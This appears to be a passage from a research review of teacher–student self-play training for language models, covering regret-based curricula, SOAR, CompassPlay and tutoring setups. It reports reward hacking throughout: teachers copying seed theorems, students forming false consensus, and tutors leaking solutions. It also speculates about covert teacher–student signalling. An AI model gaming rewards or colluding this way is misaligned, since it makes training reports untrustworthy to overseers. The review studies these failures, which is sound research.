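A second experiment used a simulated hopping robot, whose joints the teacher could twist with extra force. The cap on this force started at a tenth of the robot's own strength and rose to its full strength over 300 rounds. After that, the rule B teacher held the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher kept the task solvable, and its robot coped better when the researchers later changed the robot's mass and the friction.

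### When the antagonist is a poor yardstick

A solvable task that neither student can do gives the same scores as an impossible one, 0 and 0. If the antagonist has never managed to stack two blocks, the teacher gets no reward for assigning stacking.

The theory behind PAIRED reflects this dependence on the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues considered an equilibrium, where none of the three learners can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The protagonist could copy the antagonist and reduce regret to zero, so regret at equilibrium cannot be positive. The teacher would switch to any task with positive regret, so no such task can exist. The protagonist therefore does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, but this is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is weak. To prove that the protagonist minimises its worst possible regret, they had to assume that the teacher and antagonist also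 coordinate perfectly, so that no joint change would help them.

Both proofs apply only at equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledged that several agents learning together may not converge, since each keeps changing the problem the others face.

Noise creates another difficulty. PAIRED lets each student attempt a maze several times and subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best one. Dennis and colleagues found that this made the reward less noisy and better at identifying hard but solvable mazes. But consider a pass-or-fail task on which both students succeed with the same probability p. The true difference is zero, while with n attempts each the estimate averages

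[1 − (1 − p)^n] − p = (1 − p) − (1 − p)^n.

When the two students in PAIRED are equally good, the average regret estimate equals the teacher's average reward in Absolute Zero. With eight attempts at a task the students solve half the time, it is about 0.5. The estimate depends only on the students' success rate, so PAIRED's reward becomes a reward for difficulty.

Later systems estimate regret in other ways, which also have problems. In a navigation environment, *No Regrets* (2024) compared several of these estimates with a method that picks tasks by learnability. The methods had similar average success rates across all test environments, but the learnability method did better on the environments where students struggled most. The only regret score that matched it was the student's failure rate, which had an unrealistic advantage because it was applied only to tasks known to be solvable,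 where a perfect student would never fail. When unsolvable tasks were included, the same score performed poorly because it favoured them. *No Regrets* concludes that flawed approximations of regret had held the earlier methods back.

### Exact regret can stop the curriculum

Regret can cause problems even when it is measured perfectly. In a T-shaped maze, a student walks to a junction and must turn left or right without seeing where the goal is. It earns 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. A student that guesses averages 0, but a policy that always makes the correct turn for that particular maze earns 1, so the guesser's regret is 1 however much it practices.

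If the teacher can also assign ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the regret on those mazes is never above 0.9. The teacher keeps assigning T-mazes, where regret is higher, and the student gets no practice at the mazes it could learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) calls this regret stagnation. As in the coin-flip problem, regret counts information the student cannot have as a skill it lacks.

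They tested this with exact regret scores and ten runs per method. In the T-maze experiment, the student trained almost exclusively on T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another game, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers, for a reward of 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The teacher could hide which lever was correct, which also multiplied the rewards by 10. Guessing in the hidden version leaves a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret in the visible version cannot exceed 2. The system therefore trained the student almost entirely with the answer hidden, and the student ended up guessing even when it could see the correct lever.

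Their remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages. After each stage, it excludes tasks that look the same to the student as the ones already covered, then searches the rest for the highest regret. It also leaves the student's behaviour in the earlier situations unchanged. ReMiDi's student pulled the right lever every time it was visible and did as well as the other student when it was hidden. The method requires knowing which experiences each task can produce, which is easy in these small games but often impractical elsewhere.

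Beukman and colleagues designed the experiments to provoke stagnation, and say it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every task. Another is that current systems measure regret too inaccurately to consistently select the tasks where it is highest. Better estimates could therefore fix the weakness identified in *No Regrets* but make stagnation more common.

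### When agreement counts as a correct answer

PAIRED's students cannot raise their returns by agreeing with each other, because the environment determines whether they reached the goal. When a language model writes its own questions, there may be no such independent check on its answers.

*Self-Questioning Language Models* describes a system that starts from one instruction, such as to write algebra problems. One network plays both teacher and student. The student answers each question four times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The teacher does not supply an answer key because it has the same weights as the student and is just as likely to be wrong. Each student answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The teacher earns 1 if the four answers are neither all the same nor all different.

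For programming, the teacher writes five tests with each problem, and the student's reward is the share of tests its program passes. The teacher earns 1 if the program passes some but not all of them. Under this rule, if one of the five tests has a wrong expected result, a correct program fails that test and passes the other four, so the teacher earns full reward for its mistake.

The table gives test accuracy in percent for models with 3 billion parameters.

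| Test | Before training | Full system | Student rewarded only for the format of its answer | Teacher's role never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 79.1 | 94.8 | 82.6 | 93.4 |
| Linear equations | 44.0 | 60.0 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Competitive programming | 32.0 | 39.1 | – | 34.3 |

The post-training figures average the best accuracy that each of three runs reached within 100 steps, which favours lucky readings. Majority voting clearly helped with multiplication. On linear equations, rewarding only correct formatting produced most of the gain.

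Agreement is useful when the wrong answers differ. If five of 16 answers are correct and the other 11 are all different, the correct answer wins the vote despite a success rate below a third. But several answers can share the same mistake. In one sample from *Self-Questioning Language Models*, the student had to calculate 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It correctly calculated the division as about 3.69, but then dropped the fraction and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most of the answers dropped the fraction, the student would be rewarded for the error. The paper acknowledges that such a system cannot correct a wrong answer that it reaches consistently.

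### Seven combinations of rewards and filter

Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, deliberately created the conditions for such errors. A model with 4 billion parameters wrote short Python programs as the teacher and predicted their output as the student. The researchers varied three things:

- The student earned reward either for matching the output that Python produced, or for agreement, meaning the share of 16 answers that were the same as its own.
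- The teacher earned 1 minus the student's success rate over eight attempts. The system marked those attempts either against Python's output or against an output that the teacher had merely claimed.
- A task filter was on or off. When on, it admitted a program to training only if it ran and gave the same output twice.

The team repeated the experiment in a simpler language that has 15 operators and whose programs always return a single whole number. Accuracy before training was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the simpler language.

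| Filter | Teacher's marks based on | Student's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, simpler language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Correctness | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Teacher's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Correctness | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Teacher's claim | Correctness | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
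| Off | Teacher's claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every student improved with the filter on and almost completely lost the skill with it off. Turning the filter off also ruined performance on two related tests, predicting a program's input and writing code. Students rewarded for agreement did nearly as well as those rewarded for correctness, as long as the filter was on.

### How a false consensus forms

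Suppose a student gives 16 answers for a program that squares 3. Ten are 6, because the student doubled the number, and six are 9. Under the agreement reward, each 6 earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each 9 earns 6/16, or 0.375. The average reward is 0.53, so training makes 6 more likely and 9 less likely. Eventually all 16 answers are 6 and each earns the maximum reward of 1. Because the rewards are then all equal, training can't correct the mistake.

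Pu and colleagues measured collusion as the gap between the student's reward and its real accuracy. When the filter was off and the reward was based on agreement, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the student earned nearly full reward while getting nearly everything wrong.

The teacher's reward formula does not prevent consensus between the teacher and the student. The table shows the formulas applied to a program with a definite output, which the teacher uses to assign marks.

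| Student's answers | Student's average reward | Teacher's reward |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1 | 0 |
| All wrong and identical | 1 | 1 |
| All wrong and different | 0.06 | 1 |

A false consensus is the best outcome for both the teacher and the student. This fits the definition of collusion, although neither role has to take the other into account. Absolute Zero gives the teacher nothing for a task that the student always fails, so under its rule the teacher would get 0 in the last two rows.

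In Python, the student reached false consensus sooner with a teacher that had access to real outputs than with one marked against its own claims. Pu and colleagues think the teacher with real outputs wrote cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the student could more easily settle on a single answer. However, they also argue that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous programs, which is hard to reconcile with the first explanation. In the simpler language, the student kept an accuracy of 0.38 with the teacher that had real outputs and only 0.18 with the other, so the final scores there do not support the idea that access to real outputs does more harm.

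Students rewarded for correctness failed for another reason. Without the filter, the teacher wrote Python programs whose output depended on chance ordering, on how the computer displayed decimals, or on side effects. The recorded output was then partly arbitrary, so students learned little from being rewarded for matching it. The simpler language does not allow such programs, so students rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy even without the filter. Students rewarded for agreement still got worse in that language, so a false consensus can form without ambiguous programs.

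Each score in the simpler language comes from 150 problems, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be sampling noise, but the improvements from 0.53 to between 0.60 and 0.63 are less certain.

### A small leak in the filter

Pu and colleagues also let a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter's check leak through. The student's reward was agreement, and its marks came from the teacher's own claims. With no leak, the gap between reward and accuracy on the training tasks was 0.16. A 5% leak raised it to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was 0.651 with a 20% leak and 0.004 with a 40% leak.

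A broader average over several kinds of test did not show the damage. At a 40% leak, it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, even though the student could no longer do the task it was practising.

A 5% leak can also mean that far more than 5% of the training tasks are bad. If nine in ten proposed programs fail the check and 5% of those are admitted anyway, the system admits 4.5 bad programs for every 10 good ones, so 31% of the admitted programs are bad.

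In another run, the team kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then introduced the 5% leak. Accuracy kept pace with the strict run until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. The late leak did more harm than one present from the start, which is odd and suggests that results vary considerably from run to run.

The researchers conclude that what enters training matters more than how the system rewards it. Their Python results support this, but the filter also brings in outside information because it runs every program. A student that is never shown a correct answer still benefits from the fact that every question has a stable one. The filter did not keep the teacher producing novel tasks, though. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the teacher's outputs entered the training pool, and progress stalled once the student had exhausted the older tasks.

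### Checking that a search question has an answer

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) checks each question with the evidence the teacher used to write it, because a question about the world cannot be checked by running code. The teacher starts from a known answer, such as Castle Drogo, an English country house. It searches a copy of Wikipedia for related facts and writes a question that leads to the answer through several steps. For Castle Drogo, it asked for a 20th-century castle in Devon designed by the architect who had helped create the garden at Hestercombe House.

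Before the student attempts the question, the system gives the same model the pages the teacher found and asks it to answer without searching. If the answer is wrong, the system discards the question. If it is right, the student tries the question several times with only the search engine, and the teacher's reward is 1 minus the student's success rate. Without this check, the teacher could get full reward for questions with no correct answer.

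The teacher can still write questions that can be answered only from its own pages. If it has read five biographies, it could ask which person was born first. The model can answer from them, but a student searching all of Wikipedia doesn't know which five people the question is about. Lu and colleagues therefore mix unrelated pages into the check, which makes a question that depends on a fixed set of pages more likely to fail.

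| Check | Simple questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 36.7% |
| Teacher's pages only | 58.5% | 38.2% |
| With 1 unrelated page | 58.5% | 36.9% |
| With 4 unrelated pages | 60.0% | 41.6% |
| With 7 unrelated pages | 57.8% | 35.9% |

The check made a large difference on simple questions. The benefit of unrelated pages is less certain, because it was small on simple questions, and on multi-step questions one unrelated page did slightly worse than none.

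Some bad questions still passed the check. For the answer "Otis Williams", the teacher wrote only "Temptations singer", although the group has had many singers. The model could pick out Williams because the teacher's pages were mostly about him. When the student searched freely, one of its attempts gave David Ruffin, which was also true but was marked wrong. The teacher therefore earned reward from the question's ambiguity.

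With the check and four unrelated pages, the average score of a model with 7 billion parameters rose from 41.5% to 49.5% over seven sets of questions. But when the team added a penalty for badly formatted questions, the teacher's output became more random and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. The student then had only a small stock of old questions to practise on, and its reward rose as it overfitted to them.

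### Alliance, shared weights and consensus

These systems differ more than the word "collusion" might suggest. In PAIRED, the teacher and antagonist are designed to work together against the protagonist. They share a reward, so the teacher gains nothing by setting impossible tasks.

*Self-Questioning Language Models*, *Search Self-play*, *Survive or Collapse* and Absolute Zero all use one network as both teacher and student, but reward each role separately. If the student fails on purpose, the teacher's question earns a higher reward, but the failed answer earns a lower one, so training makes such answers rarer. When the student's average reward is s and the teacher's reward is 1 − s, the two always add up to 1, so even training the network to maximise their sum would not reward deliberate failure.

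When the teacher and student share weights, they also share errors, and training the model in one role affects its performance in the other. Lu and colleagues trained one model only in the teacher's role and then tested it as a student. Its accuracy rose from 44.2% to 52.4% on one set of simple questions and fell from 51.2% to 32.0% on a set of multi-step ones.

A false consensus arises because the system rewards answers for matching each other. The teacher and student don't have to cooperate or share weights, so a separate student with the same reward could also reach a false consensus.

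None of these experiments shows a teacher and student coordinating beyond what their separate rewards produce. Pu and colleagues did not test for such coordination, and the reward formulas are enough to explain a false consensus. Stronger coordination is conceivable in PAIRED, where the teacher could arrange the first few walls to signal the goal's location to the antagonist, and both would earn more reward. But the protagonist sees the same walls and could learn the signal too.

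Researchers could look for private signals by giving a teacher's tasks to a student that has not trained with the teacher but matches its usual student on ordinary tests. If the usual student did much better on the teacher's tasks, the two might have developed a convention of their own. The researchers would then have to rule out the simpler explanation that the usual student had practised more tasks of that kind.

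## Does rewarding improvement on fixed target problems stop the gaming?

A teacher that pads a theorem with alternatives earns a difficulty reward because the reward depends on the student's attempts at that same theorem. A system can instead test the student on a fixed set of target problems that the teacher did not write. Practice on the padded theorem then earns the teacher nothing unless it makes the student better at the target problems. Lewandowski and colleagues rewarded their teacher this way, but that teacher chose only starting positions and goals in simple simulated worlds. In 2026, researchers tried the idea on language models that write their own tasks, which gives them more ways to game a reward.

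### Training copies of the student to price a lesson

In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) built SOAR, a system for problems on which ordinary reinforcement learning makes no progress. They had a model with 3 billion parameters attempt each competition mathematics problem 128 times and kept only the problems it never solved. This left 719 of 5,000 problems from the MATH collection and 1,428 of 4,768 from the HARP collection. They used half of each set for training and the other half for the final test.

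The teacher and the student both start as copies of this model. A round of training has five steps:

1. The teacher writes 256 problems with answers, and the system divides them into four sets of 64. The teacher never sees the hard problems.
2. For each set, the system makes four copies of the current student and trains each copy on the set for 10 steps.
3. The copies and the current student all attempt the same 64 hard problems, drawn at random from the training half.
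4. Each set earns the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the current student. All 64 problems in the set receive this same reward.
5. The system discards the copies and updates the teacher.

Suppose the current student solves 1 of the 64 hard problems, and the four copies trained on one set solve 1, 2, 2 and 3. The copies solve 2 on average, so the reward for the set is (2 − 1)/64, or about 0.016.

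No verifier checks the teacher's problems. The system grades the copies' practice against the teacher's own answers, which may be wrong. Only the hard problems have trustworthy answers.

For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other teachers in the same way but with the difficulty reward from Absolute Zero, based on 32 attempts at each new problem. With that many attempts, the average reward is highest for problems that the student solves about 11% of the time. These teachers therefore had an incentive to write much harder problems than Sundaram and colleagues suggest when they describe the reward as favouring problems that the student solves about half the time.

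The researchers then took 128 problems from each trained teacher and gave them to a fresh student along with the hard training problems. The table shows the share of unseen hard problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts.

| What the student trained on | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems and the difficulty-rewarded teacher's problems | 14.1% | 9.6% |
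| Hard problems and the SOAR teacher's problems | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Hard problems and 128 human-written MATH problems | 21.8% | 11.9% |

The first row is above zero because a problem with a true success rate of 0.5% still has a 53% chance of producing 128 failures in a row.

SOAR's problems helped students more than those from the difficulty-rewarded teachers, and nearly as much as problems written by people. Extra computing power does not explain the result, since a student that made four times as many attempts at the hard MATH problems during training reached only 12.4%. The gap between the two rewards is less certain because only three difficulty-rewarded teachers were tested. Students learned little or nothing from one teacher's problems, while at least one of the other two taught well, and three teachers are too few to show how often such a failure happens. On a third collection, OlympiadBench,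 students of the SOAR teacher trained on MATH did no better than students of the difficulty-rewarded teachers (9.0% against 9.1%).

### Varied problems with wrong answers

Sundaram and colleagues also measured how varied the problems were, using a score that estimates how many distinct problems a set contains. They had another language model judge whether each problem made mathematical sense and had a correct answer.

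| Teacher | Different problems in 128 | Well-posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
| Difficulty reward | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |
| SOAR | 32.0 (trained on MATH), 34.7 (on HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |

The teacher with the difficulty reward lost about 70% of its variety as its reward climbed smoothly. SOAR's teacher kept nearly all of its variety, although its reward doesn't measure variety. Training on 64 near-identical exercises probably improves the student copies less than training on a mixed set, so repetition would do little to raise the teacher's reward.

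Nearly two thirds of the SOAR teacher's answers were wrong or belonged to problems that made no sense, yet its students did best. The researchers conclude that a problem's structure matters more than a correct answer for a student that is stuck. A student still gets some signal from a problem with a wrong answer key, because it earns a small reward for any final answer in the required form. But students trained only on the hard problems earn that reward too, so it cannot account for SOAR's lead.

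The conclusion still rests on comparing teachers that differed in several ways at once. The teacher rewarded for difficulty wrote more correct answers but far less varied problems, and the lack of variety may have hidden a benefit from the correct answers. Correcting the answers in one of SOAR's problem sets and training new students on it would separate the two effects.

### What happens when the baseline moves

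If every lesson started from the original student, the teacher could keep writing the same beginner's exercises. SOAR therefore tracks the average reward over the last three rounds. When that average exceeds 0.01, the system selects the exercise set with the highest reward in the current round. Of the four copies of the student trained on that set, the one with the middle result becomes the new current student, a step the researchers call promotion. They saw at most four promotions in a run of up to 200 rounds. In one run on HARP, the teacher's reward rose from round 18 to the first promotion at round 27, then fell because the old exercises no longer helped the stronger student. It rose again from round 80 to the second promotion at round 86.

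Because the system discards the other copies, the teacher can gain little reward by making the student forget and relearn. If a bad lesson lowers a copy's score on the hard problems from 10% to 6%, the teacher's reward is −0.04, and the next lesson starts with the student at 10% again.

A weaker student can still become the baseline by accident, because the threshold applies to an average over three rounds. If the average rewards in those rounds are 0.03, 0.03 and −0.02, their mean is 0.013, which triggers a promotion even if the best set in the last round made the copies trained on it slightly worse. Later lessons could then earn reward for restoring what the student had lost.

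But the way SOAR updates its teacher gives it no incentive to bring this about. The algorithm compares each set's reward with the average of the other three sets in the same round:

advantage of set k = R_k − average of the other three rewards.

Every reward in the round subtracts the same baseline accuracy, so the baseline cancels when the rewards are compared. If the four groups of copies reach 12%, 10%, 9% and 9%, the first set has an advantage of 2.7 points over the average of the other three, whether the current student was at 10% or at 6%. A damaged baseline raises all four rewards equally, so it doesn't make any of the sets more likely to recur.

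A teacher that planned across rounds could also write lessons worth 0.009 in every round, so that the average never passed 0.01 and the baseline never moved. After 200 rounds it would have collected a total reward of 1.8 for making the same small improvement 200 times, with the improvement discarded each time. SOAR's teacher has no way to learn such a plan, and nothing in the experiments suggests one, so this is a prediction about a teacher whose learning algorithm values future rounds.

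The protection also covers only what the hard problems test. If few of them involve geometry, for example, a promoted student may have become worse at geometry and the reward will hardly change. Improving on one kind of hard problem while getting equally worse at another doesn't raise the reward on average, because the system draws its 64 test problems from the whole training half.

### Estimating the gain from gradients

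SOAR trains 16 copies of the student in every round and keeps at most one. A full run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a fairly small model. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a method that estimates the gain from a task without training on it.

Let L_ref(θ) be the student's average loss on worked solutions to a set of reference problems, where θ stands for the student's parameters. Let g_ref be the gradient of that loss, and g the gradient of the student's loss on a checked solution to a new task. One small training step on the new task changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. For a small change Δ in the parameters, the reference loss changes by approximately the inner product ⟨g_ref, Δ⟩, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Setting Δ = −ηg gives

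L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ L_ref(θ) − η⟨g, g_ref⟩,

and therefore

improvement = L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η⟨g, g_ref⟩.

The error is proportional to η², so it becomes negligible for small steps. The estimated quantity is close to the target prediction gain of Graves and colleagues, but they measured theirs directly by comparing the loss on a target example before and after a training step.

The inner product also grows with the length of g. Suppose the student has two parameters and g_ref is (1, 0). Task A has the gradient (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and task B has (3, 4), which has length 5. The inner products are 0.8 for A and 3 for B, although most of B's step goes in a direction that does nothing for the reference problems. A teacher could raise such a reward by writing tasks with large gradients, whatever their direction. CompassPlay divides by both lengths and rewards the teacher with the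 cosine of the angle between the gradients:

cos(g, g_ref) = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

Task A now earns 0.8 and task B 0.6. But the cosine no longer estimates the size of the improvement, so a task that moves the student a tiny distance in the right direction scores as well as one that moves it a long way. CompassPlay gives the alignment reward only to tasks that the student solves in some but not all of its attempts, to exclude tasks that the student has already mastered or cannot do at all.

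### Gains on coding and mathematics

The first test used the programming tasks from Absolute Zero, with one 7-billion-parameter model as both teacher and student. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions, which the teacher never saw and the student never trained on. The table shows average accuracy over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Three coding tests | Five mathematics tests |
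|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Student only, no reward for the teacher's role | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Difficulty reward | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| CompassPlay | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Over three runs of each method, CompassPlay beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics, and its average was higher on each of the eight tests. The coding gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, but the mathematics gain is only about 1.5 times its standard error because CompassPlay's mathematics results varied a lot between runs.

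*CompassPlay* calls mathematics "out-of-domain" because the student practised only programming. But its reward favoured programming tasks whose gradients pointed in the same direction as those of mathematics problems, while the difficulty reward did not use this information. The two teachers therefore differ in whether they receive some information about the final test, as well as in their reward formulas.

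CompassPlay also uses more compute per step. Its 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. At about 69 GPU-hours each, CompassPlay led by 1.0 points on coding and 0.7 on mathematics, but at 40 GPU-hours it was behind on both.

To compare CompassPlay with SOAR, the team rebuilt SOAR from its description because no public code existed. The rebuilt version ran once, for 20 rounds, and used 109 GPU-hours. It ended at 42.2% on coding and 33.2% on mathematics, below the untrained model. This is poor evidence against SOAR itself. The team lists five departures from the original recipe, including a different algorithm for the short training runs. The rebuilt version used one model as both teacher and student, whereas the original kept them separate and trained for up to ten times as many rounds. The computation needed for each round is more informative. Every round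 required 16 short training runs and 17 tests but produced only two to four different reward values for 256 tasks, whereas CompassPlay scores each eligible task separately.

The team tested the cosine against the plain inner product in one run each, using a more compute-intensive way of estimating the gradients. The inner product was ahead on mathematics until about step 160 of 200 and then declined. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine led by 2.3 points on coding and 3.0 on mathematics.

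### Copies of a visible target

The second test applied CompassPlay to theorem proving, with the same 3,323 target theorems as Self-Guided Self-Play and separate models for the teacher and the student. The team had no set of reference proofs, so it used the student's own proofs as references. The teacher read a seed, which was a target theorem the student had already proved, and wrote a new theorem. The teacher's reward was the cosine between the gradient for the student's proofs of the new theorem and the gradient for the student's proof of the seed.

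The teacher could therefore see the problem its reward depended on. If it copies the seed, the same kind of proof works for both problems, so the two gradients nearly coincide and their cosine is close to its maximum of 1. The copy also passes the difficulty check as long as the student proves it only some of the time.

This shortcut emerged quickly during training. The team counted a theorem as a copy if its overlap with the seed exceeded 0.8. Overlap is the number of tokens (words and symbols) that the two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, copies made up 96% of the eligible theorems. With the difficulty reward in place of the cosine, the share fell below 1% by iteration 40.

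In a separate check at iteration 39, the team compared the teachers' theorems with their seeds after standardizing theorem names, variable names and spacing. Of the cosine-trained teacher's theorems, 77.5% were identical to their seeds and 92.2% were identical or nearly so. Only 0.3% of the difficulty-rewarded teacher's theorems were identical.

The reward's gradient estimate measured progress on the reference accurately, because practising a renamed theorem does lower the student's loss on the original. But the reference was a single theorem that the student had already proved, so getting better at it was worth very little.

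CompassPlay's remedy multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

reward = cos(g, g_ref) × (1 − J),

where J is the overlap with the seed. An exact copy has J = 1 and earns nothing. If a statement has 20 different tokens and the teacher renames two of them, the two versions share 18 tokens out of 22, so J is 0.82 and even a perfect cosine earns only 0.18. A theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.3 earns 0.35.

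With this factor, copies stayed below 0.5% of eligible theorems from iteration 60 to iteration 150. The table shows how many more targets each version had solved than the version with the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115.

| Teacher's reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Targets solved, compared with the difficulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| Novelty factor alone | 0% | −7.9 |
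| Cosine × novelty factor | 0% | +13.6 |

Novelty alone made results worse, so the alignment reward helped once the teacher could no longer satisfy it by copying. The full version matched the difficulty reward's final result after 93 iterations instead of 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. The saving looks large partly because both students were solving very few new targets by then. At iteration 150, the full version's student had solved 2,031 of the 3,323 targets and the difficulty reward's student had solved 2,010. Each version ran only once, and a gap of 21 theorems could easily come from chance.

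Even the teacher that mostly copied did slightly better than the difficulty reward in the same table. As in Self-Guided Self-Play, the student attempted the real targets throughout, which may have protected it from its teacher's useless tasks.

The novelty factor can also be gamed, because it compares the statements before the names are standardised. If the teacher renamed 6 of the 20 tokens, J would drop to 0.54, and the same theorem would earn 0.46 with a perfect cosine. The check at iteration 40 showed little sign that the teacher had learned to do this. After the names were standardised, 4.5% of its theorems were near-copies, compared with 2.5% for the difficulty-rewarded teacher. Computing J from the standardised statements would remove the reward for renaming.

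Sundaram and colleagues also saw copying. In early experiments they put sample problems in the teacher's instructions, but the teacher often reproduced them, so they removed the samples. Hiding the targets prevents the teacher from transcribing them, which is the easiest way to game the reward. The programming experiment with CompassPlay hid its reference problems and used no novelty factor. But it also averaged the gradients of 32 problems, and a copy of any one of them would match that average less well than a copied seed matches its own gradient. No experiment has yet varied only whether the teacher can see the targets.

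A teacher that can see the target problems does not always copy them. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the teacher read targets that the student had not solved, and it benefited greatly from them. Copying one of these targets would usually earn the teacher nothing, because the student would still fail to prove the theorem and the system only rewards theorems that the student proves at least once. The danger in CompassPlay came from showing the teacher a problem that the student could already solve and then rewarding similarity to it.

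Hiding the targets from the teacher's instructions does not remove them from its memory. Sundaram and colleagues found that their model answered 60% of MATH's official training problems correctly but only 37% of its test problems. They suspected that the model had seen some of the training problems before, so they drew their hard problems from the official test set. A teacher that had memorised its targets could reproduce them once it had learned which kinds of problem were rewarded.

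### Teaching or telling

A student can also improve on a test because its teacher has given away the answers. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) studies this with a language model that tutors another model in conversation. The tutor talks a student with 8 billion parameters through a given problem, rather than choosing the problem itself, and earns reward for the student's learning gain. The student's parameters never change, so it "learns" only in the sense that the conversation in its context helps it with the next problem.

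An earlier tutoring system tested the student on the same problem with the whole conversation still visible. The tutor could raise that score simply by stating the solution, so its designers had to add a penalty and tune its strength. Macina and colleagues propose three conditions that are meant to make teaching pay better than telling:

- **Transfer:** the test uses a variant of the problem, with new numbers or a new story, which the tutor and student have not discussed.
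- **Only the student's notes:** before the test, the system hides everything the tutor wrote, so the student can use only what it wrote itself.
- **A cost for telling:** if another model judges that the tutor stated something false or handed over the solution, the tutor receives a fixed penalty instead of the reward for learning.

The system measures the student's success rate on the variant before the conversation (p_pre) and after it (p_post), from 16 attempts each. If the rate has risen, the learning gain is

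(p_post − p_pre) / (1 − p_pre),

so a student that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the improvement still open to it, a gain of 0.5. The first measurement takes place before any conversation exists, which prevents the tutor from lowering the starting score. The reward also shrinks if the tutor writes or reasons at great length.

The researchers trained tutors with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one condition at a time, and gave every tutor the full test on 494 new problems. The last column shows how often a separate scoring model preferred the tutor's reply to a human teacher's at the same point in a recorded lesson.

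| Tutor | Learning gain | Conversations in which it gave away the solution | Preferred to a human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No cost for telling | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because 40% of that tutor's conversations were cut off before they finished.

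The learning gain hardly differed between the four tutors, although one gave away the solution twice as often as another. Hiding the tutor's words did not prevent this, because a student can copy a solution into its notes and adapt it to the variant. Giving away the solution no longer earned more reward than teaching, but it didn't reduce the reward either, so training did not discourage it. In this experiment, the explicit penalty reduced it the most. Testing on a new variant also helped, and it had the largest effect on how well the tutor's replies compared with a human teacher's.

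The ablation covers one training run and one saved model per condition, at one size, with one frozen student, so a 0.02 difference in gain means little. Another student might benefit more from working out a solution than from copying one. People might too, because they have to remember the lesson afterwards.

After training, a larger tutor with 27 billion parameters asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, but stopped giving them independent work. Macina and colleagues explain that independent work helps over several problems, while the reward depends on a test after just one. SOAR may also miss delayed benefits, since it tests each copy after only 10 to 20 training steps. A lesson that helps only in combination with a later one would get no reward.

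### What a target set costs

Measuring improvement on the targets makes the teacher's reward much harder to inflate, but also noisier. In SOAR, solving one more of the 64 problems raises a copy's score by 1.6 points, more than the 1-point threshold for promotion. Averaging over four copies reduces the noise, though all four face the same 64 problems. SOAR also gives one reward to the whole set of exercises. If a set contains 63 useful exercises and one nonsensical one, all 64 become more likely, and training discourages the nonsensical one only if similar exercises keep appearing in sets that do badly. CompassPlay scores tasks individually, but it estimates the gain instead of measuring it, and the estimate holds for one small step.

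Over 200 rounds, SOAR tests each of its 359 MATH training problems about 36 times, so the teacher might also learn to write exercises that suit those problems and little else. The final tests on unseen problems suggest that this did not happen much, but those problems came from the same collections as the targets. Part of the benefit did carry over to a different collection, OlympiadBench, where the exercises that had led to promotions raised the score from 6.9% to 10.6% when SOAR had trained on MATH, and to 12.0% when it had trained on HARP.

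A model can adapt to the form of a test as well as to its content. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports on a model that trained for three generations on tasks it had written itself. Its score rose on the system's own test questions, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers asked for the answers in a neutral way, because the model had adapted to how the test was given. They then built a separate exam of 889 questions, none of which the original model had answered correctly. After three generations, new runs answered 67, 83 and 59 of them, so the training did teach the model something, though each run still failed most of the exam.

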